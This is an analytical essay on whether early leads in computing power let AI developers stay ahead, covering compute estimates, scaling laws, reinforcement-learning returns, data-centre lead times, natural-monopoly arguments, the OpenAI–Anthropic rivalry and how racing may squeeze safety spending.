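# Early leads in computing power among AI developers: whether they last, and what the race does to safety spending

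## The claim that early computing power secures a lead

Artificial intelligence companies build and run their models on specialised chips, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. The industry calls the chips, buildings and power together "compute". Leaders of several AI companies have told investors that a developer that buys compute early and in bulk will make better models than its rivals, earn more from those models, buy still more compute and eventually be impossible to catch. If they are right, one or two companies may come to control the most capable AI. The claim also matters for safety, because a company that expects whoever gets ahead first to stay ahead has a reason to hurry.

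### What compute does and who has it

Developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's predictions fit a vast body of data. Experiments come earlier and include running small trials, generating artificial training data, and building whole models that the developer never releases. Inference means running the finished model for customers or the developer's own staff.

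Final training runs take up a small part of an AI developer's research budget. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs for its released models. They put the share spent on final runs at about 23 percent for MiniMax and 12 percent for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Most of the money therefore goes to finding out what works, and a rival that can learn this from the leader may not have to pay to discover it.

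Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. They usually disclose their compute, if at all, in gigawatts of electric power. Analysts convert this into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt rises as chips improve. For OpenAI, it was roughly half a million at the end of 2023 and about 900,000 two years later. The table gives estimates for five frontier developers from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's inputs.

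| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic (maker of Claude) | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

A developer's compute lead is the ratio of its compute to its nearest rival's. No developer had an overwhelming lead at the end of 2025. OpenAI led Google DeepMind by a factor of 1.1 on the central estimates, but the ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be the reverse.

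These figures count the computing power each developer uses, which can differ greatly from what it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and services such as recommendation systems use some of the rest.

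### OpenAI's emails of 2017

The belief that hardware decides who leads in AI is older than ChatGPT. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Elon Musk as co-chair and a major funder. Two months later, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that large clusters of chips were worth having but mattered less than ideas, which came from top people. By the summer of 2017 he had changed his mind. OpenAI (2024) released a selection of his emails to answer a lawsuit from Musk. OpenAI chose what to include, so its account of its quarrel with Musk deserves some suspicion. The technical updates have less to do with the quarrel and read like ordinary working notes.

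Researchers had learned to run a single experiment on hundreds of chips. Before that, Sutskever wrote in June 2017, a big cluster had only let Google run more experiments at once, and a university laboratory could still compete. Now the owner of a big cluster could run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. He attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly, and he thought the smallest cluster that could compete had grown 10- to 100-fold.

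A month later he sent Musk and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, a plan for building AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work). He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to the designs of Cerebras, a chip start-up. He believed reaching AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI has since committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026 alone. In the same email he predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, so his dates were poor, but he was right that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially.

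A nonprofit could not easily raise such sums, and that autumn the founders negotiated over a for-profit company. Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control. In September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They thought Demis Hassabis, the head of Google-owned DeepMind, could become such a dictator, and so could Musk if he got the structure he was asking for. They rejected his terms.

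Because hardware was so important, Musk warned in January 2018 that without drastic action "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". That December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering at zero without a dramatic change in its execution and resources. He was right that OpenAI would need billions of dollars a year, but wrong about Google. Sutskever had estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories at the time, had around 100,000 graphics chips, more than 160 times OpenAI's stock. Yet in 2022 OpenAI launched the chatbot that started the AI boom. Google spread its chips over many projects, so the ratio overstates the gap in any single contest. Even so, Google failed to hold a lead in chips that was far larger than any gap between the frontier developers today.

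### The steps of the argument

OpenAI's finance chief still makes a version of the argument. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, describes a "flywheel" in which compute yields better models, better models attract users, users bring revenue, and revenue pays for the next round of compute. Anthropic had given investors a related forecast in 2023, and an OpenAI memo returned to the theme in 2026. Spelled out in full, the reasoning has five steps, and the history of the industry offers a test of each:

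1. Money buys chips early, before rivals can get them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have competed for the same rented chips since 2023, show whether an early buyer can keep others short.
2. More chips make better models. Scaling laws, the measured relations between compute and a model's prediction error, indicate how much better. Google, Meta and xAI show how much of that gain the largest chip owners actually got.
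3. Better models bring revenue and talent. The test is again OpenAI against Anthropic, which had less compute.
4. Revenue and talent buy more chips, and the loop repeats. It could speed up if AI systems take over AI research.
5. Rivals fall too far behind to catch up. DeepSeek and other developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute are the obvious counterexamples to look at.

Friar supports the middle of this chain with OpenAI's own figures. The company's compute rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. The two grew at strikingly similar rates, but these are three data points from one company, and the cause could run in either direction, since a firm with more revenue can rent more chips. The figures also leave out rivals. Every developer can run the same loop, and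 if they all do, they all grow without any of them pulling ahead.

The last step follows only if something stops the others from keeping pace. The leaders might buy so much of the supply that little is left. Epoch AI put the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In a deliberately simple projection, the two start with a combined 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, which gives them about 80 percent within five years. That would shrink everyone else's share, but it would leave two companies at the top, each a check on the other. Alternatively, a lead might grow because each advance makes the next one easier for the company that made it.

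### Is AI a natural monopoly?

The end of the chain is a near-monopoly: one company holding most of the market for the most capable models, with no rival able to catch up soon. Economists have a theory about when markets go this way. In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would divide that quantity into Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is

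C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

AI seems to meet the condition for a natural monopoly, which is that one firm can serve the market at a lower total cost than two. Suppose a model costs F to train and c per use. One firm can serve Q uses for F + cQ. Two firms that each train their own model spend 2F + cQ to serve the same uses, so the second firm adds F to the total cost without giving customers anything more. If the two models are interchangeable, competition also drives the price down towards c, where neither firm earns back F, so few people would fund the second firm.

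Network effects could also help secure a lead. A product has a network effect when it gets better as more people use it, as a social network does. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI has a similar effect: more users supply more data, the data improve the model, and the better model draws more users.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) present this case in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* and reject it. They point out that a fixed cost keeps competitors away only if it is large relative to the market. They assume a training cost of $1 billion for a leading model, about $5 billion a year for inference, and revenue above $10 billion. A second, equally good model would then add a sixth to the industry's costs, which is wasteful but affordable.

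This calculation is flawed because it counts only the final training run. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected research compute for 2025 at around $9 billion, and Goldstein and Salib themselves cite expected revenue of a little over $13 billion for that year. A company that had to repeat all of OpenAI's research would face a large fixed cost.

Their better argument is that a follower does not have to match the leader's spending. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves about every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today would cost around $125 million in two years. Capability also rises slowly with compute, so a much cheaper model is only somewhat worse. As for network effects, developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever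 led to success. Progress then depends more on well-built practice problems than on records of what users typed. Customers' tastes also differ, and many will pay for two different assistants even if one is better on average.

I find this persuasive about prices but much less so about leads. A follower six months behind can stop the leader from charging what it likes without closing the gap. That gap would hardly matter in most industries, but it matters a great deal to someone who thinks, as OpenAI's founders did, that the first company to reach a certain level of capability could gain lasting power over everyone else.

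In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan (2025) expects the industry to become more concentrated, to the benefit of the big technology companies, which control computing, data, models and distribution channels. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world cloud market in early 2024. His main example is OpenAI, which took $10 billion in cash and cloud credits from Microsoft in January 2023. In return, OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and promised it 75 percent of profits until Microsoft had recovered its investment, and 49 percent after that.

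Corrigan disagrees with Goldstein and Salib, the two critics of the monopoly thesis, less than their conclusions suggest. Goldstein and Salib discuss only the market for models, and they grant that the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated. Both positions count against the idea that a single AI developer will pull far ahead of the others. In Corrigan's account, the developer ends up dependent on the company that rents it computing power, while in Goldstein and Salib's, imitators catch up. Corrigan's example is dated, though, because by January 2026 OpenAI was renting from several providers, as Friar reports, and had much more room to bargain.

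### Why a race might reduce spending on safety

A race here means a competition in which finishing first brings a large extra reward. In January 2018, Brockman urged OpenAI to put more effort into safety and wrote that it must not risk destroying the world "in a down-to-the-wire race". Do developers spend less on making their models safe if they believe the reward goes to whoever finishes first?

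Developers in a race have an obvious temptation to spend less on safety, because safety work uses the same resources as the rest of AI development. Testing whether a model deceives its users, or finding a training method that prevents it, requires experiments on research chips that could otherwise be used to improve the next model. Safety work also requires people with the same skills. Brockman's plan assigned algorithms, public demonstrations and safety to one software team. Safety work can also add weeks before a release, and a competitor may release first. Epoch AI thinks market pressure probably kept OpenAI from spending more time and compute on training GPT-5, its flagship model of 2025. That inference is about training, but safety tests have to fit into the same schedule.

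Anthropic's filing for its 2026 public share offering suggests that the pressure reaches even a company that presents itself as unusually careful. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reports compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. Companies write such filings to attract investors, so this one may understate what Anthropic would give up for safety.

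The effect could also be the opposite. A developer with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to be more careful, which is one reason people who worry about safety have sometimes wanted a careful company to be well ahead. Customers may also avoid a model that behaves badly, in which case some safety work pays for itself.

All of this is hard to measure. The usual measure is the safety share, the part of a developer's research compute, staff or money that goes to making models less likely to cause harm, but company accounts rarely show it. Epoch AI's breakdown of AI companies' spending has categories for research compute, other compute, staff and a remainder, but none for safety. Much safety work is also hard to classify. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

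A safety team's share of computing power also depends on the total used for comparison. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so a team with 10 percent of all its chips would have had about 20 percent of its research chips. A team's share can also fall while its computing power grows. OpenAI's compute rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, so a safety team whose share halved over that time would still have had more than eight times as many chips as before.Lastly, a budget is not a measure of research quality, and it does not include the revenue lost by holding back a finished model, which may be the most expensive precaution.

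## Scaling laws: what ten times the compute buys

The flywheel that OpenAI's finance chief describes works only if more chips make better models. Since 2020, researchers have measured this effect by training hundreds of language models of different sizes and recording how well each one predicts text. Error falls very regularly as compute rises, but each further step down takes several times as much compute as the last.

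### The experiments of 2020 and 2022

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigned probability p to the token that actually follows, its error on that token is −ln p. The loss is the average error over a large body of test text. A loss of 2 is about equivalent to the uncertainty in choosing between seven equally likely tokens, since e² is about 7.4.

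In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the paper. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the training text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The team also varied the models' shape, but changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 moved the loss by only a few percent.

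"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that a model's loss fell as a power of parameters, data or compute, as long as nothing else was in short supply. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. The paper recommended using extra compute mostly to train bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

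That advice was wrong. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to a model as its training run nears the end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for these adjustments in every run, so a result measured partway through a long run looked worse than the result of a properly finished short run would have. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind matched the schedule to the length of each run. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

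DeepMind's researchers analysed the runs in three ways. They trained each size of model for several different lengths and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which showed a clear best size. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results. All three methods showed that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. DeepMind had made a clear gain by learning to use compute better, without any more chips, and because it published its findings, rivals could use them too.

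### The formula and a worked example

The Chinchilla law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited model and B/D^β the penalty for having limited data. Together the two penalties make up the reducible error, which is all that compute can buy down. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

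Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with compute C has to trade N off against D. The best split increases N as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), and both penalties then fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the original exponents, that is about C^−0.15. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible error by about 30 percent, since 10^−0.15 is about 0.7.

For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a penalty of 0.084 for limited model size and 0.163 for limited data. Together they make a reducible error of 0.247, and the total loss is 1.94. Ten times the compute would cut the reducible error to 0.173, a hundred times to 0.122 and a thousand times to 0.085. The third tenfold increase cuts the error by half as much as the first and takes a hundred times as much additional compute. The total loss falls even more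 slowly, by less than 4 percent for the first tenfold increase, because most of it is error that compute cannot remove.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the fit. Without the original data, they recovered the losses of 240 models from the colours of the dots in a published chart. The published formula fitted these points badly, and its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The DeepMind team confirmed that the main cause was their fitting program stopping too early. Rounding in the published numbers made the fit worse.

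| | Original fit (2022) | Re-estimate (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Reducible error for a model like Chinchilla | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Share of it that ten times the compute removes | 30% | 34% |

The original formula implied an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20 and the other two methods gave a similar ratio. The corrected fit also gives about 20. It hardly changes the returns to compute, but it raises the estimated minimum error, so a richer developer has less error left to remove.

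### From lower error to a more useful model

Customers pay for a model's performance on tasks, which a lower loss may not improve. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict or matter little to anyone. A model can improve for a long time on the phrasing of news reports without getting better at accounting. Test scores usually follow an S-curve, barely moving while a model is too weak for the questions, then rising quickly, then flattening near the top. The same drop in loss can therefore improve performance a lot on one task and not at all on another.

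Small differences in loss can also come with large differences in ability. The re-estimated formula puts Chinchilla's loss only about 1.3 percent below Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher on MMLU. For example, very few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that learns it gains a new ability while its average loss hardly changes.

A slightly better model can be worth much more to a customer, partly because small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. Suppose a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 61 percent of such jobs, while a model at 98 percent finishes 36 percent. If a person has to redo every failed job, the customer may pay several times the price for the better model. A developer that is only slightly ahead may therefore earn much more, and it can spend that revenue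 on compute to improve its model further, even though returns to compute diminish.

### Turning a compute ratio into months

A ratio of compute is easier to interpret as a delay. If the leader has r times the rival's compute, and the rival's compute grows by a factor g each year, the rival will reach the leader's present level after

months behind = 12 × ln(r) / ln(g)

OpenAI's compute grew roughly fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and at that rate a tenfold gap equals about 20 months of growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year, which shortens the gap to 17 months. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year.

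| Compute ratio | Rival grows 2.5× a year | 4× a year | 5× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 14 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 30 months | 20 months | 17 months |

Central estimates for December 2025 put OpenAI's compute at about 1.5 times Anthropic's and 2.8 times SpaceXAI's. If compute grows fourfold a year, Anthropic is three to four months behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI is about nine months behind. These gaps are in total compute, so a developer that devotes a larger share of its chips to research than its rival does may be closer to that rival than its total suggests.

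The formula gives the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current level, but the leader will have advanced by then. If both grow at the same rate, the delay stays constant. The lead lengthens only if the leader grows faster than the rival, perhaps because it attracts more money or its AI systems speed up its research.

Better methods shorten the time a rival needs to reach the leader's present abilities. One common estimate is that they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.8 a year. If so, a rival whose stock of chips grows fourfold a year has about elevenfold yearly growth in effective compute. In about 11 months, it can match the present abilities of a leader with ten times its compute. This assumes that the rival learns the new methods as fast as everyone else, and that they work as well at its scale.

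### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will eventually wipe out most of the advantage of having more compute. They compare a leader whose spending on training grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer whose budget stays at $1,000. Hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by 2.8, and both developers benefit equally. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. If K is the reducible error at the start, when the two are level, the gap in loss after t years is

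gap = K × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap is zero at first, widens as the leader spends more, and then closes because both terms shrink towards zero. With these numbers, it peaks at 24 percent of K after a little over three years. After ten years, the leader is using more than 300,000 times as much compute as the meek developer, but the gap has fallen to 10 percent of K. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With the smaller exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, the gap peaks after about ten years.

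The convergence is faster still for users who only want to run a model. The authors estimate that the size of model a user can run for a fixed price grows about ninefold a year, and a model ten times larger corresponds to about a hundred times the training compute. In their data, the best cheap models closed in on the best models overall. But when they compared models by parameter count, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even widen, so the evidence for convergence in training is weak.

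One of their own calculations also shows how slowly the gap between two models becomes negligible. They calculate how much text an ideal observer, who can see both models' probabilities, would need to tell which one predicts better. The amount is inversely proportional to the gap in loss. For Chinchilla and a model with ten times its compute, their formula gives about 36 tokens, or a couple of sentences.

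A more basic limitation is that the argument concerns models learning to imitate a fixed body of human text. The amount they can learn from that text is limited, so the leader runs out of improvements and the follower catches up. A model that practises on problems and generates its own data has no obvious limit of this kind. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are unsure whether their analysis applies to such models, or to direct contests, where a small edge can decide who wins.

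### When better algorithms favour the compute-rich

The same lead author soon challenged the assumption that everyone gains equally from better algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even with gains reported in other studies, the total efficiency gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

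They then trained models of increasing size with two designs. The LSTM, standard before 2017, reads text one token at a time. The transformer, which replaced it, can process many tokens at once. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at a loss of 3.4 to 29 at a loss of 2.5. The switch to transformers, the move to Chinchilla's proportions and the smaller improvements together gave a factor of about 3,360 when extrapolated to about 10^22 arithmetic operations, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023. A developer with a millionth of that compute gained a factor of perhaps 20.

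The measured models had at most 29 million parameters, so the finding extrapolates across a roughly million-fold range of compute and depends heavily on a small difference between two slopes. It is still a serious problem for the meek developer with $1,000, whose algorithms would improve much more slowly than 2.8-fold a year.

This problem is much smaller for a frontier developer with a tenth of the leader's compute. It already uses transformers, and the Chinchilla exponents, which came from transformers, already include their steeper improvement with scale. In the paper's measurements, the efficiency of successive frontier models appears to grow 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but does not grow relative to an ordinary transformer.

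The leader's advantage may lie more in discovering methods than in using them. If a new method improves results only at large scale, a small developer could test it, see no benefit and drop it. The leader would then find it first, and would be the only one to benefit while the method stayed secret.

Data may matter more than any of this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined the published model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of the same years. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better designs for a 3.7-fold gain. Both the data and the designs were open to anyone, which supports the case for convergence. However, their largest runs were tiny, and they suspect that careful selection of text helps big models less. They also point out that many design changes saved little compute but made very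 large training runs possible, which favours developers who can afford them.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent progress has come from the reinforcement learning that follows. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI improved its flagship models for 18 months without more pretraining.

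Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a law of this second stage. They used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, which OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied in under an hour. The share of maths problems a model solved, R, followed an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the starting score, R_max the ceiling, C_mid the compute needed for half the possible gain, and s the steepness. Suppose s is 1 and the leader always has ten times its rival's compute. When the rival is at C_mid, it has half the possible gain and the leader has 91 percent. When the rival reaches 91 percent, the leader is at 99 percent. The same tenfold lead therefore makes the most difference to scores in the middle of the curve and almost none near the top.

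The ceiling depends on the method. When the team computed the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 52 to 61 percent. On these curves, no amount of compute could have made up for missing this detail. Some methods that looked better in small runs did worse in large ones, so developers with little compute can be misled here too. But the team accurately predicted the second half of a 100,000 chip-hour run from the first half, which suggests that careful researchers can avoid the most expensive mistakes.

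Most training may stop well before the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a straight line rather than a curve that flattens, so every tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute adds the same number of points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the two forms and found that both fit well, because the curve flattens only late. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics and less reliable in coding and planning. On the straight part of the curve, a tenfold lead gives the same advantage in points however large both developers become, so the argument that their performance converges fails there.

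The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, was much more pessimistic about the returns. He read the slopes off charts that OpenAI had released for its reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Giving a model 100 times more inference compute raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent. The same gain from reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times more training compute. Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total because it began at about 1 percent of training compute. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached this point with its Grok 4 model in July 2025 and that the other leading developers were close.

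By Ord's ratio, a rival with a tenth of the leader's reinforcement-learning compute could match its answers by letting its model think roughly three times as long. The leader's advantage would then be a lower cost per answer. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that they could not do before, however long they thought, and a rival cannot make up for that with more compute at inference time.

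The same reply questions Ord's numbers. OpenAI had removed the figures from the compute axis of the main charts, and there were few data points. In the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, one method improved more than twice as fast with compute as a common alternative. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, so any extra cost of longer thinking would not last. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 10,000. Overall progress also has not slowed as Ord feared. In November 2026 Epoch AI still estimated that its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models.

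The older scaling laws still describe part of frontier training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a model's loss after pretraining predicted its performance after reinforcement learning, so pretraining compute keeps some of its value. Larger models also learn more from reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Khatri's team trained two models, and the larger matched the smaller one's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

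Chinchilla's recipe is out of date, though. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that its ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Patel and Han report that frontier developers now use up to 100 times that ratio. At Chinchilla's scale, by the re-estimated formula, going that far raises loss as much as cutting the training compute nearly sixfold. In return, the developer gets a model a tenth the size, which is far cheaper to run for customers and in reinforcement learning. A company with many users has good reason to accept this trade-off, so its lead in compute may show up more in price and availability than in test scores.

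### Longer construction times

Diminishing returns mean that developers have to multiply their compute to keep improving at the same pace, and each multiplication takes longer to build. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long a project takes at different levels of investment:

| What the next increase requires | Investment | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
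| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to construction. Investors are also unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see how the resulting models sell and then decide again, so longer construction delays each decision. When Epoch AI made its forecast, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the lengthening delays to push that to around 2035.

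The slowdown had not arrived by the end of 2025, when OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts had roughly tripled within a year. Builders can also work faster than usual. For example, xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI allowed that developers could keep expanding their training runs for another year or two by giving them a larger share of existing chips.

Other sources of growth are also running out. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects runs to reach their economic limit, about nine months, around 2027. If the leading developers also come to use most of the world's AI chips, growth in their compute will depend on how fast the industry can make more chips.

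Slower growth would make an existing lead last longer. If a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute and grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, it needs 30 months instead of 20 to reach the leader's current level. A company that waits for the leader to succeed before ordering its own very large data centre could lose two or three years, unless it can rent one already under construction.

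## OpenAI and Anthropic: what became of a compute lead, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic ended 2025 with less compute than OpenAI. It then rented so much additional compute that within a year it had about as much revenue as OpenAI and an equally capable model. Leaders of both companies had told investors that catching up like this would be hard or impossible.

### Anthropic's forecast of 2023

In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck that Anthropic was showing to investors. The company hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, Anthropic wanted to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available, and expected this to cost $1 billion over the next 18 months.

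A longer extract appears in Future Timeline's *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*. Anthropic estimated that training the models would take about 10^25 arithmetic operations, on clusters with tens of thousands of graphics chips. It thought the models could begin to automate much of the economy, and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would then be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

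That amount of compute soon became ordinary. The chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could have done 10^25 operations in about six hours at 40 percent of their peak speed.

### OpenAI's memo of 2026

On 8 April 2026 OpenAI sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Anthropic had just announced a more powerful model, Mythos, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) notes, and both companies were considering selling shares to the public. Quartz reports that OpenAI's share of American companies' spending on AI had fallen from 50 to 27 percent, while Anthropic's had risen to 40 percent. OpenAI therefore had good reason to emphasize computing power, where it still led.

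Tae Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 at the end of 2027. It had already identified more than 8 gigawatts for itself and planned to have 30 by 2030. It described its growth as "materially ahead and widening".

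OpenAI then said the gap mattered because compute had become "a product constraint". A developer that cannot serve all its customers has to ration access, raise prices or hold back new products. OpenAI thought it could avoid this and keep serving hundreds of millions of people, while Anthropic would have to pass the effects of its shortage on to customers.

The last part of the argument is the flywheel that OpenAI's finance chief had described in January, in which savings from cheaper answers help pay for better products. The memo applied this to Anthropic. If Anthropic had to turn customers away, some would presumably go to OpenAI and help pay for its next data centres.

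All this assumes that Anthropic would stay on the smaller compute curve. OpenAI could count the capacity Anthropic had already arranged, but it could not know how much more Anthropic would buy after seeing the same demand.

### Amodei's case for buying less

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been making the opposite argument for months. At a conference in December 2025 he said that some players were "YOLO-ing", or betting recklessly, and that they "pull the risk dial too far". In February he said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some others, and that some companies seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". When Fortune asked him about the infrastructure race, he asked whether a company could take on too much debt by buying data centres, and added that "some people are trying". In projections given to investors, Anthropic would break even in 2028, two years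 before OpenAI.

The worry makes sense because developers order compute long before they know how much they will sell. Suppose a company orders enough for revenue to grow tenfold, but revenue grows only fivefold. It then owes money for twice the compute it needs, which could bankrupt it. A company that orders too little loses sales and annoys its customers, but it survives and can order more. A company is therefore wise to order less compute than it expects to need, at least if it can buy more later at a tolerable price.

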